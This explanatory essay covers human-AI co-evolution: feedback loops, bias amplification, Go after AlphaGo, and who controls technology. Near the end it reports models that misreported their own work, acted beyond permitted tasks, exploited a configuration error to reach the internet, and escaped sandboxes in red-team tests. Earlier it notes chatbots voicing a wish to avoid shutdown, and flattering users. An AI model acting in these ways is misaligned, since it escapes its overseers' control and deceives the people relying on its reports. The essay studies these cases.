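# Human–AI Co-evolution, Human Agency and the Claim That AI Extends Collective Intelligence

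## What does it mean to say that humans and AI co-evolve?

Human–AI co-evolution is the idea that people and AI systems repeatedly change each other's development. People build AI systems, train them on what people have written and done, and decide which ones to keep. The systems then affect what people read, buy, write and learn, and some of that behaviour becomes training material for later systems. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers all use the phrase, but not always in the same sense. Some want to describe and measure a process, while others want to recommend a way of living with machines. Much of the confusion arises because biologists use the word "co-evolution" in a more neutral sense than many writers on AI do.

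### Co-evolution in biology

In biology, co-evolution occurs when two or more species alter the course of each other's evolution over many generations. It works through reciprocal selection, in which a new trait in one species changes which variants of the other leave the most offspring, and the resulting change in the second species alters the selection pressures on the first. The relationship can be beneficial or harmful, and *Coevolution Dynamics of Beneficial and Pathogenic Microbes in Plant–Microbe Interactions* uses the term for both.

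Mutualism is a close relationship in which both sides gain. Peas, clover and other legumes house bacteria in their roots that turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds the bacteria in return. *Connecting functional and statistical definitions of genotype by genotype interactions* cites this partnership as an example of how co-evolving species shape a whole ecosystem. In parasitism, one side gains by harming the other. A bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, uses the bacterium's machinery to copy itself and kills its host in the process, as *Ecology of the gut microbiota and colonization resistance* describes. Phages and bacteria are also in an arms race, in which each side's defence or attack favours a better response from the other. Bacteria evolved CRISPR, a system that cuts up viral DNA, and phages evolved ways to disable it.

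So two species can co-evolve even when one kills the other. Species may also benefit each other without co-evolving. Oxpeckers, for example, are African birds that eat ticks off large grazing animals. Both gain, but *Host–Parasite Coevolution in Primates* doubts that the grazing animals have evolved in response to the birds. Co-evolution can also turn a harmful relationship into a mutually beneficial one. *Coevolutionary transitions from antagonism to mutualism explained by the Co-Opted Antagonist Hypothesis* models this change and cites molecular evidence that helpful bacteria evolved more often from parasites than from free-living ancestors.

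Co-evolution means only that two parties repeatedly change each other's development. Whether both benefit is a separate question. *Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) explains co-evolution through flowers and their pollinators, where mutual influence drives changes that benefit both. This is a fair description of flowers and pollinators, but it is wrong as a definition because it makes a good outcome part of the word's meaning. Whether either party is in charge is also a separate question, and biology doesn't help answer it because nobody supervises natural selection.

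### Three uses of the word for AI

In its most modest sense, co-evolution is a feedback loop in which people's choices produce data, the data shape AI systems, and the systems' outputs shape people's next choices. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) builds its definition around this cycle. Researchers can in principle test whether such a loop exists by recording what a system suggested, what the person then did, and what the system suggested after retraining. A single conversation with a chatbot does not qualify. *Socioduality* (2026), a framework for analysing bounded exchanges between a person and an AI system, distinguishes these exchanges from co-evolution because they may not lastingly change either the person or the system.

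People and AI systems have both changed a great deal in recent years, but that alone does not establish that each changed the other. Biologists have the same difficulty with evolutionary arms races. *Approximate Bayesian estimation of coevolutionary arms races* notes that the genes of a host and a pathogen can both show signs of selection without revealing how far each species drove the other's evolution.

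Some writers use "co-evolution" more ambitiously, as a theory of how technology and culture evolve. Historians can describe the history of the printing press, radio or television in these terms, and Edward Lee applied the word to humans and machines in 2020. Others borrow specific patterns from biology. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) applies the idea of an arms race to the board game Go, though only as a thought experiment. The economists Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, go further and treat AI systems as a population under natural selection, in which systems replicate when people deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power.

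Lo and Zhao start from the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 conjecture that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours, and use a mathematical model to show that this dependence is not enough. Suppose some AI systems spend part of their resources on serving humans while others spend everything on replicating themselves. If humans prosper as a result, every family of AI systems can share the benefit, including those that did not help, so the helpful systems give up resources without gaining an advantage over their rivals. They need a reward that the others don't share, and Lo and Zhao find that shared failures can provide one. Systems that run on the same model and infrastructure can all break down together, and humans may choose to restore first the ones that have served them well, so helping humans acts as insurance against these failures.

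This protection holds only if people can tell helpful systems from selfish ones and the systems continue to need people for repairs. Either condition can fail. In the model, judging AI systems takes effort, people who leave the judging to others enjoy the same benefits, and AI systems can develop the means to repair themselves. Selection may also preserve some helpful behaviour, but not enough for humans to survive. Good behaviour that depends on human restrictions tends to erode once the restrictions end. However, where AI cannot repair itself, a shrinking human population weakens AI too, so under the model's assumptions AI cannot drive human numbers to zero. These results are derived from assumptions, not observed in real systems, but they show that AI could need humans without treating them well.

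Co-evolution can also mean a proposal for how humans and AI ought to live together. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) recommends "conditional mutualism under governance", which requires that both sides contribute, that people can reverse what they have started, and that they can contest decisions through institutions. Chaffer and colleagues propose a social contract between humans and AI agents, with its rules and incentives written into a blockchain. To illustrate the idea, they list an AI trading agent as their third author. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, written for Google DeepMind's institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that general AI may arrive as societies of agents, and that people must learn to govern a network of people and agents that they are part of.

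An argument can shift unnoticed from one of these uses to another. Good evidence that recommendation systems change people's tastes would support the feedback loop, but it would not show that AI systems undergo natural selection or give anyone a reason to accept AI as a partner. The programme needs separate arguments about what people have reason to want and whether the proposed institutions would work. Even the most careful version has to add the words "conditional" and "under governance" to get a mutualism worth having.

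### Agency, control and collective intelligence

The dispute over co-evolution is largely about what happens to human agency, which is people's capacity, alone or together, to form aims and bring about outcomes that follow from them. A person who decides to learn Spanish and does so exercises individual agency, and a town that decides to close its centre to cars and does so exercises collective agency. Human control is narrower, covering only people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system or a process that depends on one. Someone can have agency without control, or control without agency. A train passenger gets where she wants to go without being able to steer, while an operator may be able to stop a system but no longer know what she would want in its place.

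A driver who moves to a new city and relies on a navigation app can reach any address from the first day, so her agency has grown. Her control may still shrink, because the app picks the route and she seldom knows why. If she never learns the streets, she will not recognise a poor route, let alone correct it. She can switch the app off, but the longer she has relied on it, the harder it will be to find her way without it.

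Pedreschi and colleagues point out that directions which suit each driver can cause chaos when an app sends too many drivers down the same roads. They cite a traffic simulation in which navigation services could raise travel times and carbon emissions once enough drivers used them. No driver intends to cause the traffic jam, and no driver can undo it by ignoring her own app. A city government might be able to, if it had some say over how the company assigns routes. Everyone has gained an ability in this case, but they have little collective control over the traffic that results.

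Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, through its members, records and institutions, to solve problems that no member could solve alone. Hospitals and scientific fields both have it. Many defenders of the co-evolutionary view hold that AI extends this ability, which can mean that AI derives from human thought, since developers train it on what people have written, that it adds to what human groups can do, or that it is accountable to them. A system might draw on the writing of millions of people without making any group better at solving problems, or without being accountable to anyone outside the company that owns it. The opposite of extension is replacement, where AI does the work in a way that ends the human contribution instead of adding to it.

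### Licklider's fig tree and Engelbart's brick

The hope of a close partnership between people and computers dates from around 1960. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) modelled this partnership on the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp, whose larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, cannot eat without the tree. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would couple just as tightly. Symbiosis in his sense requires the partners to depend on each other but not to change each other over time, so it is not yet co-evolution.

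The comparison was also unequal in 1960, because hardly anyone depended on computers the way computers depended on people. Licklider argued for the partnership on the grounds that people and computers had complementary strengths. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. His choice of problems had also often depended on what was clerically feasible. He admitted that he alone was an inadequate sample, but the observation led him to a division of labour in which people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines do the routine work in between.

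He knew that the division could go wrong. Automation had already produced large systems in which human operators handled whatever the engineers had failed to automate, and in such systems, he wrote, "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines", not symbiotic. By that test, a person who spends all day fixing an AI system's mistakes is not in a symbiosis with it, however closely the two work together.

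Licklider thought human-computer symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and found it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered their own province. He was willing to concede the distant future of thinking to machines alone, partly, he said, to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, but he expected "a fairly long interim" of joint work first. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little significant thinking on their own before 1980, which left perhaps fifteen years to use the partnership, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He wrote in his summary that people will set the goals, but in the body of the paper he qualified this with "of course, at least in the early years". He did not explain what would happen to the goals afterwards.

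Licklider knew Douglas Engelbart well, and ARPA funded Engelbart's work (Stockman, 2024, *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis*). Engelbart came closer than Licklider to co-evolution proper. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he set out to increase a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He held that this meant improving a whole system, made up of a human being, language, artifacts, methods of work and the training to use them. A change in one part spreads to the rest. For example, he argued that a writer given a machine that copies and rearranges passages will draft differently, then organise her files differently, and then take on more complicated work.

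Engelbart suspected that tools also affect language and thought. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, he had to write larger when he hurried, and his arm got tired. If every writing tool had been at least that clumsy, he reasoned, commerce and government would have kept different records, fewer people would have worked through long arguments, and the culture would have developed different concepts. The experiment shows only that a clumsy tool makes writing harder. The rest is conjecture, which Engelbart called a hypothesis, but it clearly describes the second half of the loop, in which the tools people make affect what they are able to think.

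Engelbart later named the two halves the Human System and the Tool System. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the Human System covers customs, procedures and methods, while the Tool System covers machines, media and facilities. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, Engelbart asked for explicit attention to "the co-evolution of the Tool System and the Human System". He expected this evolution to continue in any case, as it had for centuries, and thought people could pursue improvement only by facilitating and guiding it. He was therefore offering both a theory of change and a programme for improvement, in which people have only modest control.

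Engelbart's purpose was always to make groups of people more capable. Forty years on, in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2003), he described the production of knowledge as a group activity and said computers help most when they help people solve "problems beyond the compass of any single human mind". He contrasted this augmentation with automation, such as a computer printing telephone bills. The same contrast now figures in disputes about AI. Unger and Narayanan, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, say that the dominant programme in Silicon Valley aims almost entirely at automating human labour, and they call their own preference for collaboration a minority position. Stockman finds that Microsoft's Copilot matches Engelbart's vision in many respects, but she draws on Microsoft's marketing materials, which are evidence only of what Microsoft promises.

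### Neither obedient tool nor ruler

The co-evolutionary framing holds that humans and AI influence each other, and its present-day advocates define it largely by what it rejects. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, a news item of November 2026, describes two prevailing stories, one in which AI dominates humans and another in which AI is a subservient tool. In the first, AI sets the course and people adapt or resist. In the second, people have the aims, the machine carries them out, and whoever made or used it remains responsible. Influence runs mainly in one direction in both stories. The institute's working group looked at symbiogenesis, the merging of organisms into a new form of life, as an alternative to either. Google paid for part of the group's meeting, and two of the four organisers work there. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also wrote the DeepMind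 essay with a third organiser, Benjamin Bratton. Although this does not count against the idea, two of its more prominent recent statements therefore come from overlapping authors.

Two-way influence is also weaker evidence against the older stories than it looks. A user has complete control over a pencil, yet on Engelbart's hypothesis pencils still shaped how whole civilisations think. Someone can therefore accept that AI changes its users and still insist that it should follow their instructions. Refuting the tool story as an account of control would take different evidence, such as systems that act against their instructions or processes that nobody can halt. Two-way influence is also compatible with the ruler story, since phages and bacteria constantly influence each other and phages still kill bacteria.

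Advocates of co-evolution differ on how much control people should keep. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* rejects the idea that machines should simply obey, but it also treats too little reversibility as a danger. James Evans, who helped organise the Santa Fe meeting, speaks of an AI that "in some sense becomes part of us", and such a merger would be much harder to reverse than the use of a tool.

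## How do people and AI systems change each other?

Most research on human–AI co-evolution has measured influence in one direction at a time. Researchers can show people an AI system's output and record how their judgements shift, or vary a model's training data and see how the model changes. Following the same people and the same system as they influence each other over several rounds is much harder, partly because the companies that run the systems seldom share their records.

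### The feedback loop, step by step

Pedreschi and colleagues study the loop mainly through recommender systems, the programs that suggest songs, products, routes or people to follow. Suppose a listener plays a jazz record on a music app. The company trains its recommender on her choice and everyone else's. The recommender then shows her more jazz, and she picks her next record from what she sees. That pick also becomes training data, but it reveals less about her than the first one did because it partly reflects what the app showed her.

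Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that librarians, friends and television advertisers recommended things long before computers did. They think AI has changed the scale and closeness of this influence. Almost every online platform uses recommenders, which draw on detailed records of each person's behaviour, so their suggestions can fit one user far more closely than an advertisement fits a television audience. Platforms also keep lasting records of what they suggested and what people then chose. The combined effects across so many users and products are very hard to predict.

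The feedback loop is also faster, because companies can retrain a recommender with little or no human oversight. This matters a good deal for human control, because a recommender that retrains automatically can change in response to its users without anyone deciding that it should. Broadcasters studied their audiences too, but somebody had to read the figures and decide what to change.

An invented example shows how small steps add up. Suppose a user gives a share x of her attention to topic A and the rest to topic B. The system recommends topic A with share r, where

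r = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²).

Squaring exaggerates the lead of whichever topic is ahead. After each round, the user moves a fifth of the way from x towards r, and the system retrains on her new behaviour. If her share x starts at 0.60, r is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. A fifth of the gap is about 0.02, so her share rises to 0.62. The system then recommends topic A 72 per cent of the time, and she moves to 0.64. After ten rounds she has reached 0.86 and is heading for 1. A user who starts at 0.40 moves towards 0 in the same way. A user at exactly 0.50 stays there, but a small deviation from 0.50 grows by about a fifth each round at first.

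The drift depends on both exaggeration and retraining. If the system recommended topic A in exact proportion to her interest, r would equal x and her share would never change. If the company trained the system only once, r would stay at 0.69, and her share would rise slowly to 0.69 and stop. A fixed system can therefore shift her interest only a limited distance, while repeated retraining moves her share toward 1. Most experiments on how AI affects people use fixed systems.

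The toy model leaves out most of what makes real people hard to predict. Its user never gets bored, never hears about topic B from a friend and never closes the app. The model also has only one user, whereas real recommenders draw on the choices of similar users. The squaring and the fifth are arbitrary. A feedback loop doesn't have to narrow a user's interests, since a rule that favoured the neglected topic would broaden them through the same loop.

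More serious models support this. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed its users' interests, while some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing. They also describe a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Each day, police went to the districts with the highest predicted crime and discovered more crime there because that was where they were looking. Their reports were fed back into the system, which sent police to the same districts again, and the simulated crime map drifted away from the historical record. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that made the system less likely to send police back to a district as it took in the crimes they had discovered there. A fairly small design change can therefore matter a great deal, if someone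 notices the problem and has the power to make the change.

There is less evidence from real platforms. A Twitter experiment by Huszár and colleagues, which Pedreschi and colleagues also review, compared users who saw posts in reverse chronological order with users who had a personalised timeline. Personalisation amplified political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties gained more than left-wing ones. This is good evidence that a recommender affects what people see, but it doesn't show how their reactions then changed the recommender. Outside researchers usually know what users chose, but not what the platform had just recommended or how often it retrains its recommender, so it is hard to trace how users and the recommender affect each other.

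In *Social Physics*, Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) still call the study of human–AI ecosystems "emerging" and list weak causal identification among the limitations of the wider field. János Kertész also co-wrote the paper on human–AI coevolution, so this assessment comes from one of the field's own advocates.

### Machine culture

A recommender loop can run between one listener and one app. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to whole societies. It defines culture as information that people acquire from one another and that can affect how they behave. It argues that culture evolves because it has variation (people do things in different ways), transmission (they learn from each other) and selection (some ways catch on and others die out). Between 1300 and 1600, for example, Chinese gunpowder gave Europeans a new way to fight, the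 printing press changed how ideas travelled, and a revived taste for the classical world changed which ideas people valued.

Brinkmann and colleagues define machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines" and argue that AI affects all these processes at once. An image generator adds variation when it draws an armchair in the shape of an avocado. That picture recombines two familiar things, but AI can also go beyond human examples. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It found strategies that no human player had used.

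A chatbot transmits knowledge more like a teacher than a book, because it can answer questions. It might help keep a dying language alive. It might also erode a language for which it has little training data, if people use it to correct their writing and it removes features it cannot represent. Recommenders take over part of selection by determining what people see and whom they learn from. The "who to follow" feature on X, formerly Twitter, gave the largest boost to the users who were already most popular.

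In this account, people also select machines, so influence runs both ways. Developers ask human raters which of several answers they prefer and train the model towards the preferred ones, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Brinkmann and colleagues compare the raters to a teacher choosing among a student's attempts. This training has sometimes produced chatbots that endorsed more exaggerated political views or expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown, which their developers had not intended. People influence recommendation algorithms less directly. Those who post online learn what the algorithm tends to spread and make more of it, which gives the algorithm new material to rank.

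Later work also describes influence in both directions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats people's choices among AI systems as a selection process alongside the selection of ideas. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, adds that language models succeed partly because beliefs and habits cluster in a culture, such as the American association between lattes and liberal politics. The models learn these clusters from human writing and reproduce them in filtered and recombined form. All three papers offer frameworks that identify where to look for co-evolution but don't measure how strong it is, and *Machine culture* presents its predictions as tentative conjectures.

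Measuring this influence may also become harder as AI spreads. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, October 2026) distinguishes AI as a mirror of culture from AI as an engine of it. (James Evans also helped organise the Santa Fe meeting.) As a mirror, a language model lets researchers map which ideas lie close together in a society's writing. One team used a model trained on text from an earlier period to forecast the arguments that political partisans would make in later crises. But the same kind of model now runs chatbots that people consult before they form an opinion, so it affects the arguments that researchers want to forecast with it.

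Guilbeault and colleagues compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which holds that the more precisely one knows a particle's position, the less precisely one can know its momentum. In their version, better instruments for describing a culture make its future harder to predict, because the instruments also influence the culture. The problem is real, but the comparison may overstate it. No instrument can overcome Heisenberg's limit, but a forecaster could try to account for AI's influence. Whether that would work depends largely on data that AI companies hold.

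### Biases that grow between people and AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the best-known laboratory evidence, from a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder and half happier, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and the network answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. The toy recommender above would have raised 53 per cent to only 56 per cent.

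The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. When a task is noisy, leaning towards the more common answer is an easy way to be right more often. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on other sets of labels. When the labels were accurate and leaned towards "sad" by three percentage points, the network's answers also leaned by three points. When the labels were random but had the same lean, it called every group sad.

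Next, 50 new participants judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their minds. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they said "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. During the interaction, their first answer to each face, given before they saw the network's, was "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, rising to 61.4 per cent by the final block of trials. This is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (Cohen's d of 0.84). When people took the network's place in a parallel experiment, the bias did not grow. Part of the difference came from the network's answers and part from what participants believed about them. By the end, participants who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person said "more sad" 55.3 per cent of the time, and those who saw human answers labelled as AI said it 54.6 per cent of the time.

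People learned from good advice as well. In one task, 120 participants estimated the share of dots moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's. A biased algorithm, whose own estimates were off by about 25 points, pushed theirs about two points to the right. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally. This is worrying for human control, because people are unlikely to correct an influence they don't notice.

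Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 per cent of the time before briefly seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. Participants who instead saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

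Glickman and Sharot call their finding a feedback loop, but only the face experiment goes from people to AI and back to people, and only once. The network learned from one group and then influenced another, but nobody retrained it on the second group's answers, so r in the toy model stayed fixed. The dot and picture experiments show only AI influencing people, because Glickman and Sharot wrote the dot algorithms by hand and used Stable Diffusion unmodified. They also don't show how long the learned bias lasts. The results make it plausible that bias would grow with each round, because both halves of the loop exaggerate it, but a second round of training could have shown whether the growth continues or levels off.

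Flattery may be an everyday example of the same loop. Brinkmann and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on human feedback could favour systems that please their users, and noted that language models already tended to repeat users' stated views. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers were common across leading chatbots. Such answers can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, and can make them trust the chatbot more, prefer it and depend on it. If people who have come to prefer flattery then rate the next model's answers, that model will flatter more. There is some evidence for each step, but the loop as a whole is still inferred from separate findings.

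### Words that people pick up from AI

Language should be a good place to look for co-evolution, since chatbots learned their vocabulary from people and now write for a large audience, but proving anything there is unusually difficult. As *Technohybridism* (2026) explains, linguists have long described language change as an invisible-hand process, in which many people try to make themselves understood and together alter the language without meaning to. Machine-written text now contributes to this process, and its effect is hard to separate from changes that would have happened anyway.

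If a word that chatbots overuse becomes more common in lectures and podcasts, speakers may have picked it up from chatbots. Or they may be reading scripts that a chatbot drafted, in which case their own vocabulary has not changed. The word may also have been spreading already, and the chatbots may have learned it from the same trend. A convincing study would compare the word's rise with its earlier path and with close synonyms that chatbots don't favour, and would check unscripted conversation separately.

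Even then, the study would show influence in only one direction. Co-evolution would also require evidence that the altered human speech entered the training data of later models and changed how they write. Pedreschi and colleagues cite studies of a feedback loop that involves only models, in which language models lost linguistic variety after further training on text that models had written.

### Go after AlphaGo

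Go is the clearest case of people and AI changing each other, because there are decades of recorded professional games and a precise date when a stronger machine arrived. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, first trained by imitating human play from a large database, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and it went on to change how people play. Its 37th move in the second game of that match was so unusual that AlphaGo's own estimate put the chance of a human making it at 1 in 10,000.

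Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured this change across 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another program stronger than any human, to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning compared with the program's top-rated move. The program had to be stronger than the players because, as *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out, one that only equalled the best humans could not detect when they improved.

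The quality of professional play barely rose for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before 2016, a move that nobody had played before in the same sequence scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than a familiar one. Afterwards, the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

The players might simply have memorised the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the one KataGo preferred, and those moves improved too. Moves also improved later in the game, when the position is almost always one that no player has seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. Memorisation may explain some of the improvement but probably not all of it.

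The study is observational and has no comparison group of professionals unaffected by AI. But the quality of play had barely changed for decades and began to improve just as AlphaGo appeared, so another cause seems unlikely. The index relies on the program KataGo to measure quality, so any systematic error in KataGo's evaluations would carry over into the index.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, which had the control group that Go lacks. It asked 1,155 people to find profitable paths through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links, but people are reluctant to accept such losses. There were 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In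 half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, which had practised on 1,000 networks in the time that people needed for six. From the second generation on, every player was human and chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing each candidate's score but not whether the candidate was human or machine.

In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. Nine of these 15 populations still had the strategy in the final generation, long after the machines had gone, and the other six had lost it. Averaged over the four generations of learners, players in the mixed populations scored about 309 points more per network. The advantage fell from about 405 points among those who learned directly from machines to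 229 in the last generation. In each of these generations, between 30 and 50 per cent of the players understood the strategy well enough to explain in writing that one should accept losses at first.

These machines kept their influence only because people could learn the strategy and see that it worked. In an earlier experiment, described on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page, people copied an AI's better solution, but later learners did not adopt it. In a computer simulation that accompanied the 2025 study, the machines' contribution disappeared when learners copied a random player instead of the most successful one. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast Go with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold's predictions are extremely useful, but they have not yet given biologists new intuitions, so biologists still need the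 program. When people can learn what a machine has found, they gain an ability they keep without it, which increases their agency and makes them less dependent on the machine.

The experiment shows AI influencing people over several generations, but not co-evolution, because the laboratory machines learned nothing from the people who copied them. In Go, people have also found ways to exploit the machines. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* describes how researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, trained a program to look for weaknesses in Go programs that outplay every human. With this program, they found a weakness that the Go programs' own training had missed. They taught the winning strategy to amateurs, who then beat programs at the level of AlphaGo.

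*Synthetic Counteradaptation*, by Frisch, Kay and Tomei, presents the amateurs' exploit as the last of three steps. AlphaGo's 37th move is the "mutation", and Lee's equally surprising 78th move in the fourth game, which he won, is the "adaptation". The exploit is the "counteradaptation", a term borrowed from biology for one party's response to the other's adaptation. The labels don't quite fit. Lee and the amateurs were both playing against machines, so the amateurs were not responding to Lee. A true counteradaptation would have been a Go program that changed because of what Lee did.

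Human games helped to make AlphaGo, and AlphaGo changed how people play. It is less clear that these changes in human play influenced later programs. AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games, so the improvement in human play after 2016 could not have reached a program of that kind through its training data. People can still influence such programs by beating them, but a trained Go program does not learn from a defeat by itself, so its developers have to decide that the weakness is worth fixing and train it again.

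## If AI evolves, who steers it and who is responsible?

Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for 40 years, thinks people exaggerate how much control developers exercise through decisions such as retraining a losing Go program. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he argues that people cannot be losing control over technology because they never had it.

### Engineers as agents of mutation

Lee argues against "digital creationism", his term for the idea that technology comes from top-down intelligent design and that every feature of a product reflects somebody's deliberate decision. He says he believed this for most of his career, but now compares it to carrying home groceries and considering them a personal accomplishment, when they depend on centuries of work on cars, farming and trade. Software engineers likewise use programming languages, libraries and search engines that other people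 made, and Lee thinks these affect the result more than all the engineers' own decisions. He therefore calls engineers "agents of mutation", who mostly introduce variations on what already exists.

Lee argues that the culture then determines which variations survive, and he compares it to the sea in a passage he quotes from the French philosopher Alain about the fishing boats of Brittany. Every boat is a copy of another boat, and a very bad one sinks before anybody can copy it, so the sea "fashions the boats". Similarly, a product spreads if people take it up, and Lee suggests that teenagers may have done more than engineers to make Facebook what it is. Facebook also changes its users, who then change Facebook, which is the feedback loop again. Since nobody stands outside this process, Lee concludes that people can only nudge it.

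Lee reasons that if no one designed the outcome, the designers' bad motives explain little of it. He holds that Facebook's users share the blame for distorted elections, and even for the design of the software, because a different design might have emerged if they had been happy to pay for social networking. He also argues that teaching ethics to engineers won't prevent bad outcomes. He wants regulators to use incentives and penalties to influence both how companies make technology and how people use it, and he thinks educating the public may be as effective as restricting producers.

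Lee is right that nobody designs a technology from nothing, but the comparison with mutation leaves out much of what engineers do. Genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they will help the organism, whereas engineers try a change because they expect it to work, test it, and discard many of the failures before any customer sees them. A boatbuilder can scrap a boat that leaks in the harbour before it goes to sea. Lee also gives examples of tools that matter but no way to measure whether tools matter more than decisions.

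Whether Lee is right that people never had control depends on what "control" means. If it means determining how a technology turns out, he is surely correct. But someone without that power may still be able to stop or redirect a project. A city council, for example, can close a bridge tomorrow even though it can't decide what traffic will look like in twenty years. Lee's own proposals rely on this more modest power, since penalties work only if some authority can impose them. He ends by saying, correctly, that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker, though a supertanker has a crew who can steer it.

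Lee asks who "we" are, and he finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. He mentions engineers, investors and politicians as other candidates but doesn't work out what each can do. Users can leave a service, though they may lose contact with friends there. A firm can cancel a product, and a state can ban it or fine the firm. These powers are very unequal, and talking about what "we" control obscures that.

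The argument about blame has a similar weakness. People usually hold someone responsible for her part in an outcome only if she could have foreseen it and acted differently. A teenager who joined Facebook because her friends had joined had little ability to foresee the outcome or act differently, while a company that records what its users do is much better placed to do both. Users may still deserve some blame, but Lee cannot establish that just by showing that their behaviour influenced the software.

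Lee's main example of failed regulation is privacy law, which he says has produced small print and annoying pop-ups. He thinks it failed because it tried to change how companies and engineers behave. But a consent pop-up leaves the decision to the user. When people click "accept" without reading, that is a reason to doubt laws that rely on informing people. It also counts against Lee's hopes for public education at least as much as against stricter rules for companies.

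### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI has since shown that a developer can stop a model's release. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT the following month. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

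Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor at accurately reporting what it had done and at staying within the task it had permission for. A Greek summary of the same interview, Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, adds that the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user and tried to use outside tools even when this might have been unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and preventing it from giving up at the first obstacle.

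The case supports half of Lee's argument. OpenAI built a model that was less honest about its own work, presumably without intending to. But the company found the fault in its own tests and did not release the model to the public. Even Lo and Zhao, who model AI systems as an evolving population, concede that selection among them may work through the organisations that develop and deploy AI. A breeder is therefore a better comparison than the sea, because she can't dictate what a litter will be like but can decide which animals to breed from.

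In the other case, a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It then set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, from the company's statement, that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its restrictions on internet access and resumed training on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause.

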